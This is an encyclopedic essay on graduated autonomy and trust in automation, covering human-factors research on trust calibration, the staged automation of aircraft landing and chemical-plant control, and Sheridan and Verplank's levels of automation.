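# Graduated autonomy and trust in automation, from aircraft and industrial plants to AI agents

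## What do graduated autonomy and trust in automation mean?

Graduated autonomy means giving a machine more authority in stages, as evidence of its reliability accumulates. Trust in automation is how far the people who work with such a machine expect it to help them when they cannot be sure that it will. Both subjects developed in aviation and in process control, which is the running of chemical plants, power stations and similar facilities. Most of the research comes from human factors, the discipline that studies how people and equipment fit together. The same questions now arise about AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to work towards a goal over several steps.

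Graduated autonomy and trust in automation belong together because even a machine with wide authority usually has a person watching it. That person has to decide, sometimes within seconds, whether to intervene.

### Automation, authority and supervisory control

Automation is technology that carries out a function a person could otherwise perform, such as sensing, deciding or acting. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), an American report on air traffic control, limits the term to functions that people used to carry out, so a function no longer counts once a machine has taken it over for good. A car's electric starter motor was automation while drivers still had the hand crank, but it no longer is under this definition. A textbook chapter on human–computer interaction, *Automation*, quotes a broader definition that includes functions a person conceivably could carry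 out, so the starter motor still counts.

Authority is what a machine may do without a person's approval, as distinct from what it is able to do. The National Research Council used the word more narrowly, for powers that the operator cannot override. In its example, flight computers on the Airbus A320 keep the aircraft inside a set of safe limits, and pilots can exceed them only by switching some of the computers off. The computers on the MD-11 and the Boeing 777 perform much the same function but have less authority, because their limits are soft, meaning that the crew can override them. A level of automation is a step on a scale of how a person and a machine divide a task's decisions and actions. The best-known scale has ten steps.

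In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors a machine that does the task, and intervenes when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the name to an analogy with managing staff, in which a supervisor gives general directives and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report summaries of the results. Strictly, the term applies only where the computer closes a control loop by itself, meaning that it reads its sensors, acts, and reads them again without waiting for the person. More loosely, it also covers a computer that condenses data for a display or expands a command into detailed steps.

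The supervisor's work, in their account, is a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result to plan better. The supervisor makes small adjustments during monitoring at very short intervals, and applies lessons to planning only at long ones. Their simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the closing doors. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes a similar arrangement in cars, called traded control, in which the driver delegates the driving, supervises it, and occasionally takes the wheel back. The paper contrasts this with shared control, in which driver and machine steer at the same time.

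### Capability, authority and trust change at different speeds

A machine's capability can change overnight with a software update, or within minutes when fog comes in. Its authority usually changes when a designer, an employer or a regulator decides that it should. Each operator's trust in the machine changes with experience and with what colleagues say.

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), a cockpit device that detects other aircraft on a possible collision course and recommends a manoeuvre, shows that the three can change separately. According to the National Research Council, its algorithms took much longer to develop than those of the older alarm that warns of approaching ground. Engineers were still refining them in the 1990s, but authority had already begun to shift. Some pilots responded to alerts by changing altitude radically without telling the air traffic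 controller at the time, and some used the device to set their own spacing from other aircraft, just outside the range that would trigger an alert. Controllers felt that they were losing authority, and the Council thought they were right. The many false alarms in early versions also put pilots' trust at risk, and engineers reworked the detection algorithms partly to preserve it.

Graduated autonomy is an attempt to match a machine's authority to its capability, and trust calibration is an attempt to do the same for people's trust in it. Success at one does not ensure success at the other. A regulator may expand a machine's authority on excellent evidence while its operators still double-check everything, and operators may stop checking long before anyone formally allows them to.

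### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be a machine or another person. By this definition, someone who knows exactly what a machine will do, or who loses nothing if it fails, has no need to trust it.

Some other writers had defined trust as an expectation. The management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and a few authors equated it with the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See organised these definitions using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour.

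Suppose an operator at a chemical plant has watched an automatic controller hold the temperature steady all week and has heard colleagues praise it. The operator's beliefs about the controller come from these experiences, and they lead to a feeling of comfort about leaving the temperature to the machine. Lee and See define trust as this attitude. It leads the operator to form an intention to run tomorrow's start-up on automatic, which the operator may or may not carry out. Reliance is the observable behaviour of letting the machine do the task or following its advice.

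Whether operators use automation depends on more than how much they trust it. An operator may trust the controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects the choice: in a laboratory study that the National Research Council describes, Lee and Moray found in 1994 that people chose manual control when confidence in their own ability exceeded their trust in the automation, and chose the automation otherwise. Habit has some influence too. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* reports a proposal that operators lean towards manual control but dislike switching in either direction. Sometimes operators have no choice, as with A320 pilots, who have to use certain automated functions, whatever they think of them, unless they disable large parts of the flight controls. When a company imposes an aid that its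 operators distrust, some resort to what one author called "creative disablement".

Workload is the reason people most readily give for relying on automation, but the evidence is mixed. Pilots in an A320 simulator cited workload and urgency as their main reasons for using automation. Yet the experiments that the National Research Council reviewed found little or no tendency to choose automation more often as a task became more demanding. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, offers a plausible explanation. In a warehouse-management task, making the work harder did not change how often people used the automation. In a task of detecting hostile ships, with four levels of difficulty, use differed only between the easiest level and the hardest. A third experiment measured how hard people felt the work was and found that this did influence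 use. Workload may well affect reliance, then, but through the operator's sense of it, which does not necessarily change when an experimenter makes the task harder.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the studies that had measured both trust and reliance in general, which they call "dependence". The average correlation between the two across people was quite low, which suggests that trust is not the main cause of reliance. In experiments that varied an automated system's reliability, higher reliability raised people's trust ratings twice as fast as it raised their use of the system.

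*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) supports the same conclusion. In its experiment, 17 US Army aviators handled four simulated cockpit tasks at once, with automation available for each. They could switch it on themselves or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dipped. Neither their general propensity to trust technology nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. They also used it about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. How heavy their workload felt at the time did predict whether they accepted a prompt. An experiment with 17 people and five-minute trials cannot rule out a modest effect of trust, but together with the review it gives good reason not to infer trust from behaviour. An operator who leaves a machine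 on automatic all day may trust it deeply, be exhausted or be following a company rule.

### Calibration, misuse, disuse and abuse

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do, and the term also covers the process of matching them. Overtrust is more trust than the machine's capability justifies, and distrust is less. Lee and See describe two cases of overtrust. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is that some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See also distinguish calibration from the resolution and specificity of trust,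 which concern how finely trust tracks differences in capability.

Operators can act only on how capable they think a system is. Sheridan and Hennessy wrote two decades earlier that an operator who wrongly doubts a sound system spends extra time checking its low-level functions and, beyond some point, prefers to do the job by hand.

The standard terms for the resulting behaviour come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished the ordinary use of automation from three failures. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would help. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever the machine doesn't. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

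De Winter and colleagues give two examples from driving. The first is a fatal crash in which a partly automated car hit the side of a truck after its driver had reportedly ignored several alerts to hold the wheel. The second is drivers who leave lane-keeping systems off, some because the system annoys them and some because they can stay in the lane by themselves. Being able to stay in the lane unaided is a reason for disuse that doesn't involve distrust. Disuse and distrust often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

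Disuse may also be a fair response to poor design. Parasuraman and Riley blame it largely on false alarms, which are likely when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of every 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in only 1% of healthy checks. Over 100,000 checks, it will sound correctly 99 times and falsely 999 times. Although its error rates look excellent, about ten alarms in eleven are false, so an operator may reasonably learn to ignore it.

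### A worked example

An operator judges whether a pump is faulty and is right in 80% of cases. An automated aid makes the same judgement and is right in 90%. Assume that their mistakes are independent and that the operator cannot tell in advance which cases are hard. Later the aid's accuracy falls to 60%, perhaps because a sensor has aged. The table gives the expected number of correct judgements in 100 cases for operators who know their own accuracy but differ in how much they trust the aid.

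| Operator's estimate of the aid's accuracy | What the operator does | Correct with the aid at 90% | Correct with the aid at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated: 90%, then 60% | Follows the aid, then returns to own judgement | 90 | 80 |
| Overtrust: close to 100% throughout | Always follows the aid | 90 | 60 |
| Distrust: 50% throughout | Always uses own judgement | 80 | 80 |

While the aid is good, the overtrusting operator scores the same as the calibrated one, so the error doesn't show in the results until the aid deteriorates. The overtrusting operator then loses 20 correct judgements in every 100. The distrusting operator loses ten per 100 while the aid is good and none once it is bad, when the distrust happens to be justified. Another operator, not shown in the table, rightly put the aid at 90% and has not noticed the change. That operator's trust was calibrated and has stayed the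 same, but it is now overtrust, and the score drops to 60.

Operators need an accurate estimate of their own performance as well as calibrated trust in the aid, because they choose between the two. An operator who correctly judges the aid to be 90% accurate, but believes their own accuracy is 95% when it is actually 80%, will work by hand and do worse. A 2002 chapter, *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, lists misjudging the value of either the automated or the manual option among the causes of both misuse and disuse.

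Real operators usually look at an aid's answer and sometimes overrule it. If the aid is right 90% of the time, it and the operator will disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the aid will be right in 18 of those. An operator who overruled the aid only in the other eight would get 98 cases right, and this possible gain is the reason to keep a person involved at all. An operator who overrules the aid in a random half of the disagreements gets 85 right, fewer than the aid alone. The second outcome is common in experiments. Patton notes that people often lower the joint accuracy of person and machine below the machine's own because they misjudge which of its recommendations are sound.

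After the aid falls to 60%, the disagreements rise from 26 in 100 to 44, and the operator is right in 32 of them. An operator who still forms a judgement before looking at the aid's answer could notice that rise, but one who has stopped sees no change until the consequences appear in the plant. Noticing may not be enough if the work feels hard. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of how people comply with automated advice, describes how they may keep deferring to an aid on difficult problems when they would do better alone, a habit that Wickens and Dixon compared to clinging to a "concrete life preserver".

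## How did aircraft and industrial plants first hand control to machines in stages?

Aviation and industry both gave machines more authority in steps, but the steps differed. Aviation regulators let an automatic system do one job, landing the aircraft, in worse and worse visibility. Plant owners attached a computer to a process that simpler controllers already regulated, then decided how much of the operators' and controllers' work it would take over. In both fields, a person eventually could no longer serve as the backup, so engineers installed a spare machine.

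### Autopilots and controllers before computers

On 18 June 1914 Lawrence Sperry, whose father Elmer had founded the Sperry Gyroscope Company, flew a Curtiss flying boat over a crowd at Argenteuil, near Paris. He was competing in a contest organised by the Aero Club of France. According to *Aircrew and Automation* (1985), he stood up and held his hands in the air while his mechanic, Emile Cachin, walked out on the wing. The aircraft stayed level, and the spectators could see the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that control roll, moving by themselves.

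The device relied on gyroscopes, which keep their direction when the aircraft around them tilts. In a later Sperry stabiliser that Time magazine described, a tilt closed electrical contacts, which moved the control surfaces until the aircraft was level again. The pilot of the Ford aircraft that carried it hardly touched the controls except at take-off and landing. In 1914, Sperry had handed over only the task of keeping the aircraft steady, and he still decided where it went. His evidence that the device worked was the stunt, during which he stood at the controls in case it failed.

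Factories were handing over similar work to machines. A process controller measures something such as a temperature, compares it with the value the operator wants, called the set point, and moves a valve to reduce the difference. Controllers operated by air pressure were standard in the oil, gas and chemical industries by the end of the 1940s, according to Pitt's *Taking a Look Back at Control*. The operator could change the set point at any time, or switch the controller to manual and move the valve directly.

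Owners installed these controllers because they were profitable. Pitt writes that in US refineries, automatic controls doubled the capacity that a dollar of investment could buy between 1930 and 1940. The change was also hard to reverse. In 1951 government officials asked the American designers of a refinery for Asia to remove most of its automatic controls, so that thousands of people could have jobs watching gauges and working valves, even if performance and quality suffered. After careful study the designers replied that this was impossible because such plants now depended on automatic control. No workforce could take over all the valves, although an operator could still take over any one of them.

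### From automatic flare to automatic landing

Landing took much longer to automate. The Instrument Landing System (ILS), which became an international standard in the late 1940s, transmits one radio beam to guide an aircraft towards the runway's centre line and another to guide its descent. Early versions were accurate enough only down to about 200 feet, where the pilot had to see the runway or abandon the approach. Britain had more reason than most countries to go lower, since winter fog, thickened by coal smoke, could close Heathrow for days.

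In 1945 and 1946 the British government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit as part of its aviation research establishment. Within a few years the unit had concluded that a fully automatic system was the most promising approach. Charnley, its superintendent, described the resulting system in *Blind Landing* (1959). The autopilot followed the instrument landing system until it needed more accurate guidance, then switched to magnetic cables beside the runway and a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground. The unit had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings by October 1958. Charnley concluded from the statistics of these trials that the system landed an aircraft much more precisely than a human pilot did.

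That was good evidence of how the system performed when every part worked. But the system had a single channel, meaning one chain of sensors, computer and motors, so one broken part could disable it or, worse, push the aircraft off course just above the ground. The unit and its industrial partners spent much of the next decade working on that problem.

In 1959, British European Airways ordered automatic landing for its new Trident airliner. According to *Automatic Landing* (1964), the Trident was designed from the outset to take the complete system eventually, and the airline introduced it in stages. It first automated the flare, which begins about 50 feet up and raises the nose so that the wheels touch down gently.

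On 3 June 1965 the Air Registration Board, which certified British aircraft as airworthy, approved automatic flares in the Trident. A week later, according to *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), 80 passengers flying into Heathrow became the first in the world to experience one on a scheduled flight. The crew still steered, so the landing was not fully automatic, although some later accounts, among them MiGFlug's *Hawker Siddeley Trident*, call it the first automatic landing by an airliner in passenger service. The crew had to see the runway, normally well above the minimum height, before they switched off the part of the autopilot that controlled roll. They then kept the aircraft lined up by hand and watched the autopilot manage the descent. A thumb button on the control yoke disconnected the autopilot entirely.

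The weather that day was fair, according to *The first autoland in commercial service?*, a thread on a pilots' forum. Tridents had made fully automatic landings without passengers in March 1964, and until the Board gave its approval, crews could use the automatic flare only on training flights. Automation of the landing therefore reached passenger flights at a stage when the pilots could see everything the autopilot did and could easily have done it themselves.

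Engineers next added automatic throttle control. As they improved the ILS beam that marks the centre line, crews could leave the roll control engaged for longer on each approach, until the autopilot was flying the whole landing. How much the pilots needed to see was still unsettled at that point.

### Categories of visibility

In 1965 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, adopted a scale for landings in poor visibility, based on a British working document of 1961. The scale combines two measures. Decision height is the height at which a pilot must climb away if too little of the runway environment is in view to land. Runway visual range is how far along the runway a pilot can see its markings or lights.

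| Category | Decision height | Lowest visual range, 1960s | Lowest visual range, later revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet | 800 m | 550 m |
| II | 100 feet | 400 m | 300 m |
| IIIA | Below 100 feet, or none | 200 m | 175 m |
| IIIB | Below 50 feet, or none | 50 m | 50 m |
| IIIC | None | No limit | No limit |

Each step down leaves less room to correct a mistake. On a standard approach, an aircraft is about 6,000 feet from touchdown at a height of 300 feet, and about 2,000 feet away at 100 feet. At 180 knots, a small course correction that takes ten seconds covers about 3,000 feet. A pilot who first sees the runway at 300 feet has time for that correction, but at 100 feet it is too late, so the autopilot must have already lined up the aircraft by then. Approval for each category therefore covered the airport's equipment and the crew's training as well as the aircraft.

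British regulators certified the Trident for Category II in February 1968, for Category IIIA in May 1972 and for Category IIIB in 1975, ten years after the first automatic flare with passengers. They were still writing the rules as they certified the aircraft. In *Autolanding and Safety* (1968), Mayes warned readers that the requirements were not yet in the official British code and existed only as technical notes and working drafts. Mayes, who worked for the Trident's autopilot supplier, attributed this to the Board's reluctance to devise arbitrary rules for such a new operation.

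The French airline Air Inter has a better claim than the Trident to the first truly blind landing in scheduled service. According to *Trident Autoland*, another pilots' thread, an Air Inter Caravelle landed in actual Category IIIA conditions on a commercial flight on 9 January 1969, after tests that had begun in 1963. The threads date the French authority's approval to either March 1967 or November 1968, and the later date fits the landing better. MiGFlug dates the first blind landing to 4 November 1966, but the Trident had no approval even for Category II until 15 months later, so that flight was probably a demonstration.

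### One accident in ten million landings

The British standard allowed an automatic landing system to cause no more than one accident in ten million landings. Engineers could not confirm such a rate by counting landings, because the Trident fleet had made only about 50,000 automatic landings in service by 1980. They instead estimated how often each component failed and used fault trees, diagrams of how small failures combine into a disaster, to calculate the risk for the whole system.

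A rough calculation with invented figures shows why one channel was not enough. Suppose a channel fails once in 1,000 hours, and a failure is dangerous only in the last 30 seconds before the aircraft is safely on the runway. The chance of a failure in those 30 seconds is about one in 120,000, more than 80 times the permitted accident rate. With three channels, any two of which can outvote the other, two would have to fail in the same 30 seconds. If failures are independent, the chance is about one in five billion. A design error or an electrical fault common to all three channels would invalidate this estimate, so the Trident's channels had no elements in common.

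The number of channels determines what happens when one fails. If a system has two and they disagree, it cannot tell which is wrong, so the safe response is to disconnect both. Engineers call a system fail-passive if it disconnects without disturbing the flight path and leaves the pilot to take over. A fail-operational system can lose a channel and still complete the landing. The automatic flare of 1965 used two channels, which was acceptable because the pilots could see the runway and had their hands on the controls.

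For Category III landings, the Trident used three channels, each producing a physical output. If one differed from the other two, torque switches disconnected it and the remaining pair carried on. A further failure would disconnect everything. At first the switches were too sensitive and disconnected healthy channels, which the manufacturers fixed by allowing some slack in the mechanism. The VC10, a long-range airliner, achieved the same result with two self-checking pairs, one of which could take over from the other.

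Pilots could still disconnect the autopilot or order it to climb away. If the system lost its redundancy above the decision height, the crew could divert or accept a less demanding category of landing. Below that height, the crew were no longer supposed to take over after a single failure. They relied on the remaining channels, which were more likely to land safely than a pilot who could see almost nothing.

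Not everyone took this route. US officials at first preferred to keep pilots in control and give them better aids, but changed their minds after sending a Douglas DC-7 to Britain in 1961 to have the British system fitted and tested. The Caravelle qualified for Category IIIA with a single-channel autopilot, partly because it landed gently. The airline that flew the VC10 cut back its automatic landings in 1974 because they did not pay. In 1989 Alaska Airlines pilots landed a Boeing 727 by hand in Category III fog, using a display that projected guidance into their view of the runway. European authorities were reluctant to approve such mixed systems, but later accepted them. Landing in fog required very reliable guidance, but a human pilot could sometimes follow it instead of an autopilot.

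### Computers in refineries and chemical plants

In 1954, according to *Measurement and Control Basics*, a Hughes Aircraft computer called DIGITAC controlled an aeroplane in flight by changing the autopilot's set points. Ramo-Wooldridge, which had lost the Air Force competition to Hughes, repackaged its own aircraft computer for industry as the RW-300, which became the first computer to run an oil refinery process. Engineers had understood for some years how such a computer might run a plant, and Stout and Williams (1995), in *Pioneering work in the field of computer process control*, attribute the delay to a lack of small, reliable and fairly cheap machines, and of companies determined to sell them.

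Engineers could connect a computer to a plant in three ways.

| Arrangement | Who or what chooses the set points | What moves the valves | If the computer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The operator, with the computer's figures | Conventional controllers | The operator carries on without the figures |
| Set-point control | The computer | Conventional controllers | The controllers carry on, and the operator sets them |
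| Direct digital control | The operator or another computer | The computer | The valves need some other form of control |

A diagram in *Process Computer Control Concepts* (1959) shows a plant with ordinary controllers and a computer that advises the operator by supplying "operating guides" in real time. Computers were also recommended for more than advice. In *How To Plan Computer Control* (January 1959), Phister explained that the systems then on order would adjust the set points of pneumatic controllers. The controllers would handle very rapid changes, and the plant could return to conventional control if the computer failed. Phister put the full cost, including instruments and engineering, at $200,000 to $300,000.

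Two months later, at Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, an RW-300 took over the set points of a unit that turned propylene into petrol. Pitt gives the date as 12 March 1959. ISA's *Your letters*, an engineering society's correspondence page, gives 15 March and names a different process, but the Computer History Museum's *Computers in Control* describes the same process as Pitt. Every hour the computer measured the product's composition and adjusted 19 settings. The share of propylene converted rose from 80% to 91%, and the $98,000 computer paid for itself in less than three years.

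Texaco and the computer's maker decided between themselves how much control to hand over at Port Arthur, without an outside body setting a target as one had for automatic landing. Their evidence was yield and cost. They could hand over a lot of control in the first step because the plant could fall back on the controls already on the control room wall. Pitt notes that engineers often borrowed the computer for other calculations, since a plant with set-point control kept running when its computer was off. By January 1960 another RW-300 was running an entire ammonia plant for the chemical company Monsanto.

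In 1962 ICI, the British chemical company, went further by letting a computer operate valves directly at its soda ash works in Fleetwood, Lancashire. The computer, a Ferranti Argus 200 identical to the one in a British guided missile system, took readings from 209 inputs and operated 90 control valves. The Science Museum Group's *Argus 200 process control computer* entry describes it as "said to be" the world's first direct digital control of an industrial process. An account from inside Ferranti, at Our Computer Heritage, calls the installation experimental and says it ran until the works closed.

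A computer in this arrangement repeats a small calculation for every valve. In the version that Kloch and Schoeffler (1964), in *Direct digital control at the threshold*, set out, it measures the error, which is the gap between the set point and the reading, and then applies a rule:

change in valve position = A × present error + B × previous error

A and B are constants that engineers tune for each valve. With A at 2.1 and B at −2, the valve moves by 8.4 − 6, or 2.4 units, when the error grows from 3 to 4. If the error stays at 3, the valve still moves by 0.3 units at each reading until the error disappears. Potential users agreed that one reading a second was enough for flows, one every five seconds for pressures and one every ten for temperatures.

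Monsanto tried this on a distillation column with ten control loops at Texas City, using an RW-300 to imitate the simpler computer that the job needed. All ten loops responded at least as well as they had under conventional controllers, and most responded faster and more smoothly. The projected saving for a plant with 200 loops was $500 to $1,000 per loop.

The operator could override the computer from a manual station. If a reading went outside its limits, the computer sounded an alarm and returned control to the operator, who then took over a process that was already going wrong. Computer failure was the larger worry, because it could shut down the plant and spoil its product, whereas a failed pneumatic controller affected only one loop. Users therefore demanded that a computer be available 99.95% of the time, or all but about four hours a year. Kloch and Schoeffler thought existing computers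 would have to become about ten times more reliable to meet that demand.

### Did plants climb the steps in order?

Some owners moved in stages from advice to set-point control and then to direct digital control. Kloch and Schoeffler describe companies that first attached a computer only to gather data, because they needed a mathematical model of the process before a computer could improve it. They also describe computers whose recommended set points reached the controllers "either automatically or through an operator", so a plant could move from advice to set-point control with little new equipment.

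The industry as a whole, though, did not adopt these arrangements in order. In June 1962, more than three years after Port Arthur and in the same year as Fleetwood, Standard Oil of California was presenting a new IBM system at its El Segundo refinery. According to a photograph caption at Calisphere (1962), an online archive, the computer detected changes in the process and gave the operator the information needed to act. All three arrangements were therefore in use at once, and a company buying its first computer could choose among them.

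Pitt finds that process companies hesitated to move to the highest stage, direct control by a single computer, partly because they owned many conventional controllers and partly because they feared the computer would fail. In 1975 the Japanese company Yokogawa introduced the distributed control system, which spread the work over many independent controllers and adjusted them from a higher level, much as the RW-300 had.

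A deeper problem with the ladder is that its steps transferred different things. Set-point control took over the operators' decision about what temperature or flow to aim for. Direct digital control mostly took over work from pneumatic controllers, which had been moving the valves for decades. If the owner also removed those controllers and the manual panel, operators lost their fallback.

### Paper mills with and without a way back

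At International Paper, an American company, control moved both to computers and back to people. *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (Richardson, 2011), a memoir by an engineer who joined the company's process control group in 1975, begins with IBM 1800 computers that changed the set points of conventional controllers. Richardson was "a bit spooked" to see the knobs turning by themselves. The computers ran several optimising routines successfully, but people often still ran the processes by hand. The 1800 ended up as little more than a data recorder, though nobody had decided to reduce its authority.

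The group also connected a cheaper computer, the SPC-12, directly to the valves. Vibration shook its circuit boards loose, and chemicals in the air corroded its wiring. Whenever it stopped, the mill had to add an extra operator, and at one mill an engineer had to drive about four hours with spare parts to restart it. Richardson writes that no mill with an SPC-12 would give up its manual or conventional backup. The group then switched to the ROLM 1602, a sealed computer built to military specifications. These computers ran reliably at a mill in Natchez, Mississippi, where one could also take over some of another's work.

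For the next mill, at Texarkana, manager Jim Chappelle asked for a backup computer that could do everything the main one did and take over without disturbing the process. Richardson's team loaded identical software on both and used an external device to select which was in charge, because it would have been dangerous for both to control the valves at once. A program checked every 20 milliseconds whether to switch, and the team estimated that a changeover had to take less than a quarter of a second. In 1981 the company opened a mill at Mansfield, Louisiana, with no manual backup, so the mill could not run without the computers. Like the Trident's designers, the company's engineers had replaced the human fallback with another machine, although here a failure would mean lost production and the company needed nobody else's permission.

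The best-known account of how such changes looked to operators is Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, the source of Lee and See's example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Zuboff studied three paper mills among other workplaces. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, she cared less about what computers produced than about how it felt to work with them. The mill operators had learnt over years to judge pulp by sight, touch and smell. After the mills introduced computers, they worked in a control room and had to judge the pulp from figures on a screen.

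That change suggests a reason operators might reject a controller that has little to do with its record. When they could no longer check a reading against the pulp, they lost their main way of telling whether the controller was acting on an accurate one. They also had practice running the process by hand, at least until their skill faded. Richardson's memoir suggests a simpler reason, that some early computers broke down a lot. But the breakdowns he lists happened to the SPC-12 on the mill floor, while the IBM 1800s were in offices, so they may not explain why people manually ran the processes the IBM 1800s were meant to control.

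Whatever their reasons, operators could reject a controller only because the mill still ran without it. At Mansfield they had no such choice.

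## What are levels of automation, and do they help designers?

Researchers first proposed levels of automation to describe how a person and a machine could divide a task, and later tried to use them to predict how well people would perform. Designers' use of levels as descriptions has spread from undersea robots to ships, cars and AI agents. The levels are much weaker as predictors of performance, because most of the evidence comes from students in laboratories, and the few studies of professionals either conflict with that evidence or measured something else.

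### Fitts's list and Jordan's objection

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, who were planning research on air traffic control, listed what people and machines each do better. Thomas Sheridan's textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* reproduces the list. People were better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts long afterwards, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, storing information briefly and then erasing it, and reasoning deductively. The list is nicknamed MABA–MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

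A designer could use it by breaking a job into functions and giving each one to whichever side did it better. But the answers go out of date. Sheridan notes in his book that sensors and computers now outperform people in several of the categories where Fitts favoured people. The method also requires data on how well people would do each function in a plant that does not exist yet, and Price concluded in a 1985 review that such data "probably never will" exist. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), think Price has been right so far.

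In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan objected to comparing people with machines at all, arguing that they are complementary. An engineer who can describe a person's contribution precisely enough to score it against a machine's can probably build a machine to do the same thing, so the comparison will always tend to favour the machine. It also leaves out what the two can do together. In the earlier example of the faulty pump, Fitts's method would give the job to the aid because it was more accurate, but an operator who knew when to overrule the aid would have done better than either alone.

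Jordan thought work on dividing functions had stalled because of "faulty concepts", and that collecting more facts would not help. Critics of levels of automation quoted him on this more than 50 years later.

### Ten levels for an undersea robot

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how much a computer could help someone operate a robot on the seabed. A teleoperator is a vehicle or mechanical arm that a person controls from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, murky water made remote control difficult, and nobody could yet build a robot to do varied underwater jobs by itself. The practical option was to add some computer assistance and keep the person in charge.

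The report included a ten-level scale. Most later writers use a condensed version, which the table paraphrases from *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011).

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
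| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Suppose a robot arm has to grip a stuck valve. At level 4, the computer highlights the best place to grip and the operator moves the arm. At level 5, the computer moves the arm once the operator presses a button, and at level 6 it moves the arm after a countdown unless the operator stops it. The computer does the same work at levels 5 and 6, but if the operator is distracted, the arm moves only at level 6. From level 7 up, the operator has no say in the decision, and the levels differ mainly in what the operator finds out.

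Sheridan writes in his book that he and Verplank proposed the scale to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. They never intended it as design guidance. Sheridan later remarked that the levels had been "taken more seriously than were expected".

The one-line descriptions in the condensed version also leave out most of what the person does. Johnson and colleagues point out that the 1978 table ran to three pages and showed what both the person and the computer did at each level, with arrows between them. For example, the person might request options or approve an action, and the computer might start the action and report on it. The original title also limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", such as choosing one grip on one valve, but later writers applied it to whole systems.

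Some of the wording changes in the condensed version matter. At level 6, the 1978 computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but the condensed version allows only a restricted time for a veto. At level 10, the 1978 computer can still choose to tell the person what it has done, while in the condensed version it ignores the person altogether.

Condensing the levels further can produce categories whose descriptions don't fit every level in them. According to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical standards for ships, merged the ten levels into four: manual (level 1), smart (2 to 5), semi-autonomy (6 and 7) and autonomy (8 to 10). Semi-autonomy in this scheme has a "human in the loop", but at level 7 the computer tells the person only after it has acted.

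### Separate levels for four functions

The ten levels mostly concern choosing and carrying out an action. They barely cover machines that only collect or interpret information, as many alarms and displays do. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each function has its own level, so a system has four levels instead of one.

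The cockpit collision-avoidance system TCAS shows how this works. If another aircraft is six nautical miles away and closing at 720 knots, or 12 nautical miles a minute, the two could meet in 30 seconds.

| Function | What TCAS does | What the pilots do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Queries nearby aircraft by radio and receives their replies | Look out of the window when they can | High |
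| Analysing it | Calculates the time left and warns of a threat | Check the display | High |
| Choosing an action | Recommends one manoeuvre, such as a climb | Normally follow it, but may refuse | Medium |
| Carrying it out | Nothing, in the usual installation | Fly the manoeuvre by hand | Low |

No single level describes this system well. Calling it level 4 because it suggests one action would overlook that pilots depend on it almost entirely to detect threats. The profile also makes it easier to see what a modification would change. For example, on some newer Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the recommended manoeuvre, which raises only the last of the four levels.

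Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed criteria for setting the levels. A designer chooses a provisional level for each function, then considers its likely effect on the operator's workload, situation awareness (understanding what is happening and what will happen next), complacency and manual skill. If the level still looks acceptable, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do.

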